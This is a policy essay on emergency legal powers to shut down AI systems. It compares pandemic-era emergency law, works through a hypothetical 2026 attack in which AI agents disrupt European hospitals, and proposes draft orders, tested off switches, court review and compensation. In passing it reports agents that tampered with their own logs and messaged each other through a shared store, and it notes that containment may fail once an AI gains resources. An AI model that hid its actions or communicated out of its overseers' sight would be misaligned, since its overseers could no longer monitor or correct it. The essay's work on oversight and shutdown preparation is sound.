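On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government override any statute by decree for as long as the emergency lasted. Under the constitution, such decrees normally lapse after fifteen days unless parliament extends them. The new act gave parliament's consent in advance, including for decrees not yet written, and had no end date. It also made spreading falsehoods that hampered the response punishable by up to five years in prison.

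Hungary's parliament could have repealed the act at any time, but the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, controlled two-thirds of the seats. His government used its powers for purposes that had little to do with the virus. It created special economic zones and gave their tax revenue to county authorities instead of towns, although the counties had no role in the pandemic response. It also delayed the release of public information and suspended new asylum applications.

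The first act ended in June 2020, which seemed to disprove the fear that Orbán would rule by decree indefinitely. But in November parliament passed a similar act, this time with a 90-day limit. When that act expired on 8 February 2021, the government ended the emergency and declared a new one the same day, which restarted the fifteen-day period for its decrees. Parliament passed a third act fourteen days later and extended it three times, until the end of May 2022.

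That May, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify an emergency. The government immediately declared one over the war in Ukraine. According to Chiru, a fourth act in June again approved future decrees in advance and kept 37 of the pandemic decrees in force. One of these decrees let public bodies delay their answers to freedom of information requests. The war emergency was still in force in 2025.

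From November 2020, Hungary's emergency acts had sunset clauses, and extending the decrees required a two-thirds majority. Lawyers usually recommend such safeguards, but neither helped, because the governing party had that majority and kept voting for renewal. A time limit on AI shutdown powers would be just as weak if the same party could always renew them and nobody outside parliament could enforce limits on their use.

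### Emergency powers that outlasted the emergency

Most countries lifted their pandemic restrictions, though some took much longer than others. Estonia's state of emergency lasted 65 days. Romania's emergency regimes lasted 718 days, and France's lasted 861, counting the transitional rules between its formal emergencies.

Chiru found sunset clauses in the Covid laws of 13 of the 31 countries, but only Britain and Denmark also required the government to review how the laws were working. Under a sunset clause, legislators must vote again to keep a law, but without a review they may have little evidence of whether it worked. For an AI shutdown, the review could be a short government report on who had lost access, whether the attack had stopped, and what the provider had since fixed.

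Emergency methods of lawmaking seem to outlast the restrictions. Greek governments used emergency decrees during the financial crisis and again in 2020. In Italy, Griglio saw the pandemic decrees as speeding up an existing trend. By the time France's anti-terrorist state of emergency ended in 2017, parliament had written versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Poland's governing coalition went further in 2020 by including last-minute changes to the electoral and criminal codes in its crisis bills.

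Drawing on earlier disasters and the first wave of the pandemic, Bjørnskov and Voigt forecast that some pandemic measures would probably outlast the virus and weaken democracy for years. They were right about Hungary but too pessimistic about lockdowns, which nearly everybody wanted to end. An AI shutdown order might last longer if it affected one unpopular company whose customers could switch to a rival, because few voters would press for its repeal.

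### Were governments bound or unbound?

Ginsburg and Versteeg conclude that courts, legislatures and regional governments limited what national leaders could do during the pandemic, contrary to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's argument that law cannot really constrain a government in an emergency. They also conclude that such checks tend to produce better-reasoned decisions. Böck and Kettemann (2024), in *The Pandemic's Comparative Impact on Constitutional Checks and Balances within the EU*, put more weight on the early imbalance, when in most countries the executive took the central role and parliaments could hold only very limited plenary sessions.

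The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Ginsburg and Versteeg looked for resistance from other institutions and found plenty, but a court can resist one rule while ministers write many others. Szöcsik (2023), in *Research Outline*, agreed that the evidence did not support the idea of an unbound executive, but noted that nobody had yet compared parliamentary oversight systematically. In most of Europe, governments seem to have acted largely alone in the first weeks and faced real limits later.

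An AI crisis might be over before those limits appeared. Ginsburg and Versteeg think the checks worked partly because a pandemic moves slowly, information about it is spread across the country, and national leaders need local authorities to carry out their decisions. They expect governments to face fewer constraints in a national security crisis. An AI attack could move as fast as a military one, but private companies would hold much of the important information. In July 2026 Hugging Face had the records of the break-in and OpenAI had the agents, while governments had neither.

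Ministers would therefore need those companies' help to find the right system and switch it off, and a company that refused could slow them down sooner than parliament could. Such a refusal is a poor substitute for a vote or a court hearing, because the company would be protecting its own business. It would also give little protection to a customer whose data centre operator was willing to obey.

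## One AI crisis under each country's law

In this section's hypothetical crisis, it is 6 pm in Paris on Friday 4 December 2026, and AI agents are locking hospital staff out of patient records and cancelling operations in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The agents all use one closed model, meaning its American developer has never released the weights. The company runs the model in data centres in Ireland and Virginia and sells it to Europeans through an office in Dublin.

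Some of the agents' programs run on the hospitals' own machines and call the model over the internet. Others run on rented servers abroad. The company says a faulty update to hospital software may have caused the trouble. It will suspend any account the hospitals can identify, but the agents keep opening new ones. The company refuses to shut down the model for everyone because thousands of organisations use it, including other hospitals.

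*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that imagining one crisis is enough to work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need. In this scenario, the hospitals have already detected the attack, so the hard part is finding a legal power that can take effect before morning.

### The powers available on Friday night

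The table shows the power each government would probably use first. The hours are estimates in Paris time and assume that officials already have a draft order and can reach the person who must sign it. A question mark shows an answer that is uncertain for some other reason, usually because no court has ruled on the point. Italy has two rows because the company might ignore the first order.

| | Power and who signs | Finding needed | Who must obey | Earliest effect | Lapses without parliament | Judge who could suspend it |
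|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Emergency regulations, secretary of state | Disruption of health services threatens serious damage, and no other law would work as well in time | Network operators, data centres and hospitals in Britain | Midnight | 7 days after Parliament receives them | High Court, within hours (?) |
| Germany | Cyber security order, BSI official | Serious danger from harmful traffic (?) | Telecoms companies with over 100,000 customers | 9 pm | Never | Administrative court, within hours (?) |
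| France | Exceptional circumstances, prime minister | Grave events, no adequate law, no narrower measure ready | Internet providers and data centres in France | Saturday morning | Never | Council of State, in about 48 hours |
| Italy (privacy order) | GDPR urgency procedure, president of the data protection authority | A privacy violation that cannot wait for the Irish authority | The AI company, for data on people in Italy | 9 pm | Never, but the authority's board must confirm it within 30 days and it can last only three months | Civil court, in days or weeks (?) |
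| Italy (decree-law) | Cabinet and president of the republic | Extraordinary necessity and urgency | Whoever the decree-law names in Italy | Saturday morning | 60 days, retroactively | Administrative court, in days (?), for an order made under it |
| Spain | State of alarm, cabinet | A public calamity (?) | Networks, data centres and other businesses in Spain | Saturday morning | 15 days | Administrative court, in days (?), for an order made under it |
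| EU | Interim measure under the AI Act, Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | The AI company, throughout the EU | Saturday evening (?) | Never | President of the General Court, in days or weeks |

Only the Italian privacy order and the Commission's measure target the AI company. The others mainly bind companies and hospitals inside one country.

An order requiring network operators to block the model's internet addresses would still help, because the programs on the hospitals' machines would stop working once they could not reach the model. The agents on rented servers abroad would keep running until somebody identified those servers and blocked their traffic too. A hospital can block the addresses on its own connection without an order, and should do so first, but a small clinic may have nobody on duty who knows how.

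In every country, a judge would ask whether suspending accounts, as the company offered to do, could have been enough. Officials should immediately send the company the account details from the hospitals' logs, and record how long each suspension takes and how soon new accounts appear. If agents are still getting in at 8 pm, the government has good evidence that suspending accounts does not work.

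### The quickest orders

Germany and Italy could probably both have an order in force by 9 pm, because a single agency in each country can issue one without a cabinet meeting.

Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, would order the big telecoms companies to block the model. The BSI could easily show a serious danger, but it is less clear that the traffic counts as harmful. An agent's request to the model looks much like a request from a doctor's dictation software, so the companies could hardly block one without blocking the other. The BSI could limit the order to the hospitals under attack, which would lose their AI tools for the night while clinics elsewhere kept theirs. It should also declare the order immediately enforceable, in case an objection would otherwise suspend it.

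The Italian order would apply to the company itself and cover the servers in Virginia as well as those in Ireland. When an agent opens a patient's file, it sends the contents to the model, so the company is processing health data. OpenAI obeyed a similar order in 2023. But this company has a Dublin office, so the Italian authority would also have to explain why it cannot wait for its Irish counterpart.

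The German, French and Spanish data protection authorities could use the same urgency procedure, though their internal rules may not let one person sign an order at night. Britain's regulator would have to give 24 hours' notice. The Irish authority could ask the High Court in Dublin to order the company to stop, as it did with X in 2024. The company would find it hard to defy a court in a country where it has an office and servers, but nobody has tried this route against a cyberattack.

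A privacy order leaves the company to decide how to comply. The company probably cannot separate Italian patients' data from everyone else's, so it might have to stop its agents everywhere. Because it has already refused a general stop, it might prefer to risk a fine that would arrive months later.

The Italian prime minister could also use the 2019 cyber security decree-law to switch off the company's products inside vulnerable Italian networks. A committee of ministers responsible for national security must first approve this, according to the text in Certifico's *DL n. 105/2019* (2022). Camera dei deputati's *D.L. 105/2019* (2019) notes that the prime minister then has 30 days to inform parliament's security committee, and no vote follows. The power would be useful if a hospital had installed the agents itself, but it would not stop an attack from outside.

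### Britain's wider power

British emergency regulations would take longer to draft than the German or Italian order but could do more. A single set of regulations could require network operators to block the model, data centres to preserve their records and hospitals to disconnect infected machines.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* calls these powers a last resort, so the minister's lawyers would first have to rule out other laws. The government has made this easier by admitting in a policy paper that it has no legal power to direct the organisations affected by an intrusion like the one into American water, energy and transport networks that the United States attributed to China in February 2024. The paper covers health among other sectors. A minister could show it to a judge as evidence that no other law was available.

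The bill meant to fill this gap is not yet law. The House of Lords is due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, as Howse reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026).

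Because hospitals are already cancelling operations, a secretary of state could clearly sign the regulations alone. Under the UK's 2004 Act, the regulations stay valid even if the minister wrongly fails to consult the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish authorities. The Act expressly lets regulations apply at sea, as far out as the continental shelf, but does not mention companies in other countries.

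If Parliament let the regulations lapse, anything people had done under them would remain valid. A British data centre that disconnected a customer would therefore be legally safer than an Italian one acting under a decree-law that Italy's parliament later failed to convert into law.

### Saturday's orders, and a call to Washington

France and Spain would probably act on Saturday morning. The French prime minister could sign an order on Friday evening, but the TikTok block in New Caledonia took until the next day to put in place. In 2010, Spain's cabinet also took until the next day to declare a state of alarm after air traffic controllers walked out. Because the AI service is based in Dublin, either government would also have to notify Ireland and the Commission of a block.

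NEPIC contrasts the gap in Britain's powers with the shutdown powers the EU already has under the AI Act. In this case Britain would probably still act first. The most likely breach of the Act would be a failure to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the Commission's small evaluation team would have to establish that overnight. But one EU order would cover all 27 member states, though not Britain.

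None of these orders is certain to stop the servers in Virginia, but the American government could stop them. At 6 pm in Paris it is noon in Washington. If the Commerce Department sent a letter like the June one at 1 pm Washington time and this company obeyed as quickly as Anthropic did, the model could be off by midnight in Paris. Every hospital that relied on it would lose it too, and European governments would have no say in when it came back.

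### If the weights were open

Suppose the company had published the weights in October and thousands of people had downloaded them. The agents would no longer need the servers in Ireland or Virginia, because they could run copies of the model on rented machines anywhere.

The Italian privacy order and the Commission's measure would do almost nothing against this attack, because the company would have no accounts to suspend. The Commission could make the company stop offering downloads, which might slow later attacks. Blocking the company's addresses would also do almost nothing against this attack, and an export control letter from Washington would come two months too late.

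Powers over machines and buildings would become more useful. British regulations could require every data centre in the country to check whether its machines were contacting the hospitals and to disconnect any that were attacking them. Spanish officials could take similar steps under a state of alarm. German police and the Italian data protection authority could also give orders to data centres on their own territory.

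Each of these orders works only on machines in one country, and only after somebody has found those machines, which could be on Friday night or the following week. The BSI's power to have malware removed remotely might be the most useful. If the agents' programs on the hospital computers were simple enough to remove this way, it would not matter where the copies of the model were running.

A government could not enforce a blanket ban on running the model, and such a ban would affect thousands of harmless users. It could also stop the people investigating the attack from using the model, as it would have done at Hugging Face in July.

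One changed fact would make most of the Friday night plan useless. The same thing happened to Britain's pandemic plans. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading a virus.

They also tried rating which government capabilities different AI crises would require. In some cases where humans had lost control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute, so lacking any one of those 12 would defeat the response. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and call the results illustrative. Still, the open-weights version of the hospital attack looks similar. Officials would have to trace the machines, reach hosts in several countries and clean the hospitals' systems, and the attack might continue if they failed at any one of these.

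### How far the pandemic record carries over

During the pandemic, judges often accepted restrictions that governments had imposed quickly and on uncertain evidence. A government defending an AI shutdown order would cite those judgments, but a pandemic and an AI crisis differ in several ways.

An AI order is easier to defend than a lockdown because it restricts a few companies instead of confining everyone. Most of the loss is money, which the state can repay later if the order was wrong. Even the Spanish judges who found home confinement unconstitutional accepted the closure of most shops. But the government would have to explain why it had singled out one company, or it could lose in court, as Austria's government did over shop closures. In the hospital case the explanation is simple, since the logs record which model the agents are calling.

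Evidence is a bigger problem and makes an AI order harder to defend. Anyone could look up the infection rate in 2021, but on this Friday only the company can see who opened the accounts and what instructions the agents received. If the company said its records supported the theory of a faulty update, the government could not check.

Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in October that the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks. The country's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists who could test whether the model is capable of such an attack, but they could not tell from those tests what it had done that afternoon. If the company refused to hand over its records, though, a judge could reasonably give less weight to what it said about them.

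Some of the evidence might also be secret, for instance if an intelligence agency suspected that a foreign state was directing the agents. In *A. and Others v United Kingdom*, the case about detained terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights also held that the suspects had to know enough about the allegations to answer them. A company losing customers could not claim as much protection as a person in prison, but a European court would be unlikely to accept an order that, like the American one in June, gave no reasons.

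The shortage of time helps the government at first. As in the RT France case, judges would probably excuse a minister who signed at 9 pm on Friday without first hearing from the company, and they would assess the decision by what officials could have known that evening.

That advantage would not last long. Germany's Constitutional Court warned against relying on an old forecast when it considered a law that had applied for months, but the forecast behind an AI order could be out of date by Sunday afternoon, once investigators have read the hospitals' logs. Official reports could arrive too late to help with the first decision. Under the British bill, organisations would have 24 hours to send a first notification of an incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report, according to Business Quarter. Here, the notification would be due by Saturday evening and the fuller report by Monday evening.

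An emergency order against an AI provider is harder to enforce than a lockdown, because local police could stop people in the street, while the provider is usually abroad. The order is also harder to defend in court, since a judge may ask what it achieves if the company will ignore it, as DeepSeek did in Italy. British network operators would obey a British order to block the model, but the minister would then have to show that blocking it at home protects hospitals from agents running elsewhere. Even if the clause on foreign AI companies that Smith describes becomes law, British officials will need an American company's cooperation to carry out an inspection in California.

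Finally, stopping a widely used model itself causes harm. Lockdowns did too, but governments could exempt hospitals from them. A general stop would directly affect hospitals, because one hospital may be under attack while another uses the same model to schedule ambulances. The government would have to show that patients would suffer more if the model kept running, and nobody would have the figures at 6 pm on Friday. A general stop would therefore be harder to defend than many of the pandemic rules.

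A narrower order would avoid much of this harm. It could stop the agents and leave the ordinary chatbot running, or exempt hospitals that had accounts before the attack. Only the company knows for certain which accounts those are. If it will not identify them, ministers will have to choose between cutting off some hospitals' tools and leaving the attackers connected.

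## Preparing the law in advance

In the hospital attack, ministers would lose hours finding a legal power, drafting an order and working out whom to call. Governments could do most of that work beforehand. Some of it requires new law and some requires equipment. Perez's study of AI incidents helps to show when each is missing.

### What was missing when nobody stopped the AI

Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on each incident and recorded what had stopped the AI system or, if nothing had, what could have. Perez settled disagreements under rules written beforehand and left out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

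The system was stopped in 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 of these cases, government agencies gave orders in 58, courts gave orders in 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut the system off in 34. Built-in technical cut-offs worked in only 32.

The other 972 incidents, about 80%, fall into three groups:

- In 340, somebody could have pressed a switch or used a legal power but did not.
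- In 506, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use.
- In 126, somebody would first have had to develop the technology.

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, belongs to the second group. Researchers documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. A Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016 belongs to the third, because its cameras could not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky.

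Among the cases where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was the missing element in 92% of those involving economic harm, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm. It was the missing element in 14% of those involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The 14% figure is weak evidence that new law would do little against AI agents, because it rests on 35 incidents, and of the 30 in which technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles and only six involved software agents. A car that cannot detect a lorry needs better sensors, but people can already switch off the machines running an agent in a data centre once they know which ones they are.

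The study has other limits. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. Perez also counted deepfakes as a legal gap, though nobody can reliably screen them out by technical means either, so classifying them differently would have moved many cases into the third group. A database of harms will also miss many problems that somebody stopped in time. The study's 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often attempts to stop AI fail, but the study is good evidence that many harmful systems had nobody in charge of stopping them.

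The same gap exists in the law. Of the forty instruments Perez surveyed, seven have binding rules on stopping: the EU's AI Act, one Californian law, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law cover stopping a system that is already running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it.

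### A trigger and a standard of evidence

Most existing laws either depend on whether a company has broken a rule or leave the company to judge the danger itself. Under one of the Korean laws, by contrast, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. The hospital attack would clearly qualify, and nobody would have to prove that the provider had broken the law. This power would not cover an attack on banks, so a European version should also list essential services.

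The legal trigger for emergency powers should not depend on why the AI system is causing harm. On the first evening, officials may not know whether the agents are disobeying their operator or following a criminal's instructions, and the patients are in the same danger in both cases. A definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it would still help the people who monitor AI systems, and Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on both.

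Mengesha and colleagues warn that arguments over where a threshold lies can prevent any action, as they have in climate negotiations. A law could reduce this problem by requiring less evidence for less damaging orders. For example, officials could need only reasonable suspicion to order a company to preserve its records or suspend one account for a day. To disconnect a data centre customer, they might need reasonable grounds to believe that the customer's machines were taking part in an attack. They could withdraw a model from everyone only if serious harm was happening or imminent and narrower orders had failed or would clearly fail.

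The standard of proof should also rise with time. At 9 pm on a Friday, a minister can have little more than reasonable grounds. By Monday, investigators will have read the logs, so renewing the order should require the minister to show that the model is probably responsible. An automatic trigger like the one in Germany's lockdown law would suit only the least disruptive precautions.

### Incident reports and company data

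Officials cannot use any of these powers until somebody tells them about the attack. California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) suggests 24 hours for every incident relevant to national security. Under this proposal, a provider would write a document before releasing a model, arguing that the model posed no threat to national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, so the provider would have to report near misses too.

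This definition is clever because it spares lawmakers from predicting every kind of accident. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly available models, so it would have left out the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. Even a wider rule would have come too late in that case, because OpenAI found the evidence only a week after the peak.

Victims of an incident often learn of it first, so the law should require them to report it too. The AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to inform the provider of a serious incident first and the authorities afterwards. Perez proposes that they inform both at once. Governments can also learn of dangers from employees. California and Connecticut bar developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and Somani and colleagues recommend similar protection elsewhere.

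The recipient must also be able to act on the report. In California it goes to the Office of Emergency Services and in New York to an office in the Department of Financial Services, but Perez points out that neither state's law specifies what these offices should do next.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank that found Britain's powers inadequate, proposed in 2025 that ministers should be able to demand information from AI companies in a crisis, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. The proposals were for a planned British AI bill, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The power to demand information may be the most valuable, since in the hospital attack only the company could see who had opened the accounts. The law should list the records a company must hand over within an hour, such as account details, payment data, the agents'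 instructions and the location of every running copy of the model. It should also require the company to keep a copy of these records where its agents cannot alter it, because the July agents tampered with their own logs.

### Draft orders and the people who sign them

Britain once prepared for war in this way. By 1939 every department had its part of the War Book, with checklists, staff rosters and instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing. Some future ministries already existed in shadow form. Parliament granted the emergency powers on 24 August, ten days before Britain entered the war, and ministers had made 377 sets of regulations under them by the time the war ended.

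An AI version could be much shorter. Its core would be a set of draft orders, with blanks only for facts that nobody could know beforehand:

| Part of the order | Ready beforehand | Added on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The statute and section, checked by government lawyers | Any second statute that also applies |
| Recipient | Legal names and night-time phone numbers of large providers, data centres and network operators | Which of them must act |
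| Action | Standard wording for suspending an account, disconnecting a machine, blocking an address and withdrawing a model | The account, machine, address or model |
| Reasons | A heading for each condition in the statute | The evidence, and why a milder measure is not enough |
| Exceptions | Emergency services and people investigating the attack | Named hospitals and other users |
| Expiry | 72 hours after signing | The exact time |
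| Restart | Who decides, and how a company applies | What the company has to fix |

The departments found the War Book difficult to use. It was based on the assumption that people who had never seen it could operate it, but Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who helped to prepare it, wrote that this assumption "proved to be fallacious". According to Mason, ministers also struggled to manage its measures because they did not understand how those measures depended on one another. An AI plan would have the same weakness if officials kept it locked away until a crisis. The minister, the deputies and the duty officials should rehearse it at least once a year, with at least one rehearsal at night and without warning. In April 2026 the head of Britain's armed forces confirmed that the government was writing a new War Book, which could include a chapter on AI.

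An emergency response also needs someone in charge. Korea's law lets any agency head act, so each agency could end up waiting for another. The American executive order of June 2026 gave AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of AI crisis beforehand, which would take very few resources. The law should also let named deputies sign if a minister can't be reached.

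Their advice comes from the pilot study that rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, against imagined crises. The researchers rated each capability themselves, at most twice, and judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Coordination between institutions came near the top of almost every ranking, whatever strategy they assumed a government would follow. The ratings are too few to decide a budget, but they support fixing coordination first.

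The British government is reviewing its main emergency law, but the law will probably not change soon. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) asked the public between July and October whether the definition of an emergency and the conditions for making emergency regulations were still right. It promised a response within twelve weeks, by 27 December. Any change to the Act would need a new Act of Parliament.

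The review also takes up a recommendation from the Covid inquiry, under which the government would consider using the 2004 Act as a temporary framework at the start of a serious emergency, until Parliament passed a more specific law. This would suit an AI crisis well, especially if that law was already drafted. For now, the Cabinet Office tells planners at every level not to assume that emergency powers will be available. That is reasonable advice for a council preparing for floods, but central government still needs to have the AI regulations ready.

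China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Guidelines issued in September 2025 for companies offering generative AI sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do before, during and after an emergency.

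European governments could usefully copy the severity levels, so that a duty officer knows whom to alert. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, and say that its rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The guidelines also leave much of the work to the company, which may not have noticed that its agents are attacking somebody.

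### Off switches that somebody has tested

The power to order a shutdown is of little use if whoever receives the order has never tried one. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at each point where someone can interrupt it. These points include the model, the servers, the power supply and the connections through which the agent uses other services, such as email or a hospital's database. Cutting one connection may not be enough, because the agent's program can try another. In the July attack, the agents passed messages to one another through a shared store of software components that they were only meant to read. Closing that store, which was a further point of interruption, might have broken up the group without switching off any model.

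No single company controls all these places, so Perez wants a joint plan that binds every company needed for a stop. The response to the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008, shows why the plan should be compulsory. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the worm, but one participant said nobody could force the others to do anything, "because they'd quit".

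A test should check whether the shutdown leaves systems in a safe condition, as well as whether the machines stop. If an agent is stopped abruptly while moving patient records between systems, some records could end up in neither. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to come to a halt "in a safe state", but it does not define that term. For a hospital, it might mean that the agent finishes or reverses the current transfer and refuses new tasks. The law could also require a delay before an agent's most dangerous actions take effect, for example by keeping deleted records recoverable for a day.

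The shutdown channel could become a target, since anyone who could fake a minister's order could switch off a hospital's software. Providers and data centres therefore need a way to check within minutes that an order is real, using a system that the agents cannot reach. Hospitals also need to practise working without AI. Perez suggests a duty to maintain a minimum service, such as deciding which patients to treat first.

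Even a well-tested switch has limits. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

### A judge by Sunday

A judge should hear a company's challenge to a shutdown order within about 48 hours, as in France. Other countries could match that speed by keeping a judge on call and maintaining a list of independent technical experts. The order should normally stay in force until the judge rules, and the judge should be able to narrow it instead of cancelling it. For instance, if a company's AI agents are dangerous but its chatbot is harmless, the court could let the company restart the chatbot that day.

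Secret evidence makes this harder. Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 lets a civil court hear sensitive material without the company or its lawyers in the room. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the company's interests but cannot normally discuss the secret material with the company. This is a serious handicap in a technical case, because the company's engineers may be the only people who could spot a mistake in the evidence.

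The government could reduce the handicap by preparing an open and a secret version of its evidence. The open version might list, by number, the accounts that had attacked three hospitals between 2 pm and 5 pm. The secret version would explain how an intelligence agency had linked them to a foreign state. The engineers could then check the part they understood. The court would also need security-cleared judges, advocates and experts on call, since clearance can take months.

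### Expiry, restart and compensation

Perez proposes that each order should end after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. The order should also say what the company must do before restarting and who decides whether it has done so. Without such rules, a company can fix the fault and still stay offline because no official wants to take responsibility for letting it restart.

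The company should not certify its own repair. A public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could run the test, with a deadline of perhaps three days. If the body missed the deadline, the government would have to persuade a judge to keep the order in force. Access could return in stages, first for hospitals and people defending networks, then for users of the ordinary chatbot, and finally for users of the agents. A data centre should be able to reconnect unaffected customers as soon as it has isolated the machines involved in the attack.

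Compensation would make innocent companies more willing to obey. Under German police law, the state already compensates a company that the police enlist against a danger it did not cause. Spain's emergency law denies compensation to people responsible for the act that caused their damage. An AI law could combine these rules by having the state pay a data centre's lost fees and a clinic's extra staff costs, then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible for the attack. The law would also prevent customers from suing anyone who obeyed the order in good faith.

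A provider whose model was involved in the attack should usually get no compensation. Honest mistakes are harder to settle. Suppose the minister shuts down a model on good evidence, and investigators find on Monday that a faulty hospital update was to blame. The order may have been lawful, but the provider has lost a weekend's business for the public's benefit and has a fair claim to compensation for at least part of the loss. Compensation could be very large for a popular model, so parliament might cap it.

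The same rules should apply whichever law the government uses. Otherwise ministers might choose a law because it is cheaper to use, as critics suspected the Czech government of doing in 2020.

### Agreements with the countries that host providers

European governments will often need help from the US government, and from the Irish government if the provider has its EU office in Ireland. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis, so that governments only have to adapt and approve them when one comes. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments were willing to agree.

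The precedent is encouraging but not very close, since the negotiators in Kigali did not have to finish overnight. Wilkinson and colleagues also think that competition between the United States and China makes binding global rules almost impossible at present. A modest agreement between allies seems more realistic. It could say:

- which office in each country answers the phone at night
- what evidence one government must send before the other asks a provider to suspend an account or withdraw a model
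- how soon the other government must reply
- how much warning allies get before a government withdraws a model that they use to defend their networks

The last point would have helped Britain in June 2026, when the US government refused its request for an exemption. But an agreement could not guarantee an exemption, because a government may ignore the agreement if it thinks its own security is at risk. European defenders would still need a second model that no foreign government could switch off. Preparation is simpler with Ireland, because other EU countries could draft the required notice of a block in advance.

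### Would ministers use the powers too readily?

The main objection to preparing emergency powers in advance is that governments may use them in ordinary politics. Mason notes that British governments repeatedly invoked the Emergency Powers Act 1920 between the wars, mainly against strikes. A minister with an order already drafted might likewise use it against a chatbot that embarrassed the government.

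Governments do not always use emergency powers just because they have them ready. According to the Cabinet Office, ministers have never used the 2004 Act's emergency powers in the 22 years since Parliament passed it. Mason cites the legal scholar Clive Walker, who thinks politicians dislike admitting that a crisis is beyond their control and want to avoid the parliamentary and court scrutiny that comes with the Act. The amount of scrutiny attached to emergency powers therefore seems to have a large effect on whether governments use them.

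Mason also cites Benmelech and Monteiro, who studied 115 conflicts and found that war typically lowers a country's score on a democracy index by 13%, with the decline lasting up to a decade. They concluded that democracy's resilience depends on political constraints. Because the study covers wars rather than unused powers, it cannot show whether an AI law would be safe. Mason uses it to argue for designing emergency powers openly and in advance, which is easier than adding limits when people are frightened.

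Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers for AI to have triggers defined in advance, legal limits that judges enforce, and strict transparency. If the courts were independent, these safeguards would probably stop a minister from shutting down a chatbot that was merely embarrassing. They would be weaker against a government like Hungary's, which could keep renewing its powers because it controlled parliament. Requiring a judge to approve every renewal after the first would help, as long as the government did not also control the judges.

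Strict safeguards may also lead officials in a hurry to use an older law with fewer safeguards, as British ministers did in 2020. Parliament should therefore apply the new law's time limits, duty to give reasons and court review to every order to stop an AI system, including orders that ministers make under older laws.
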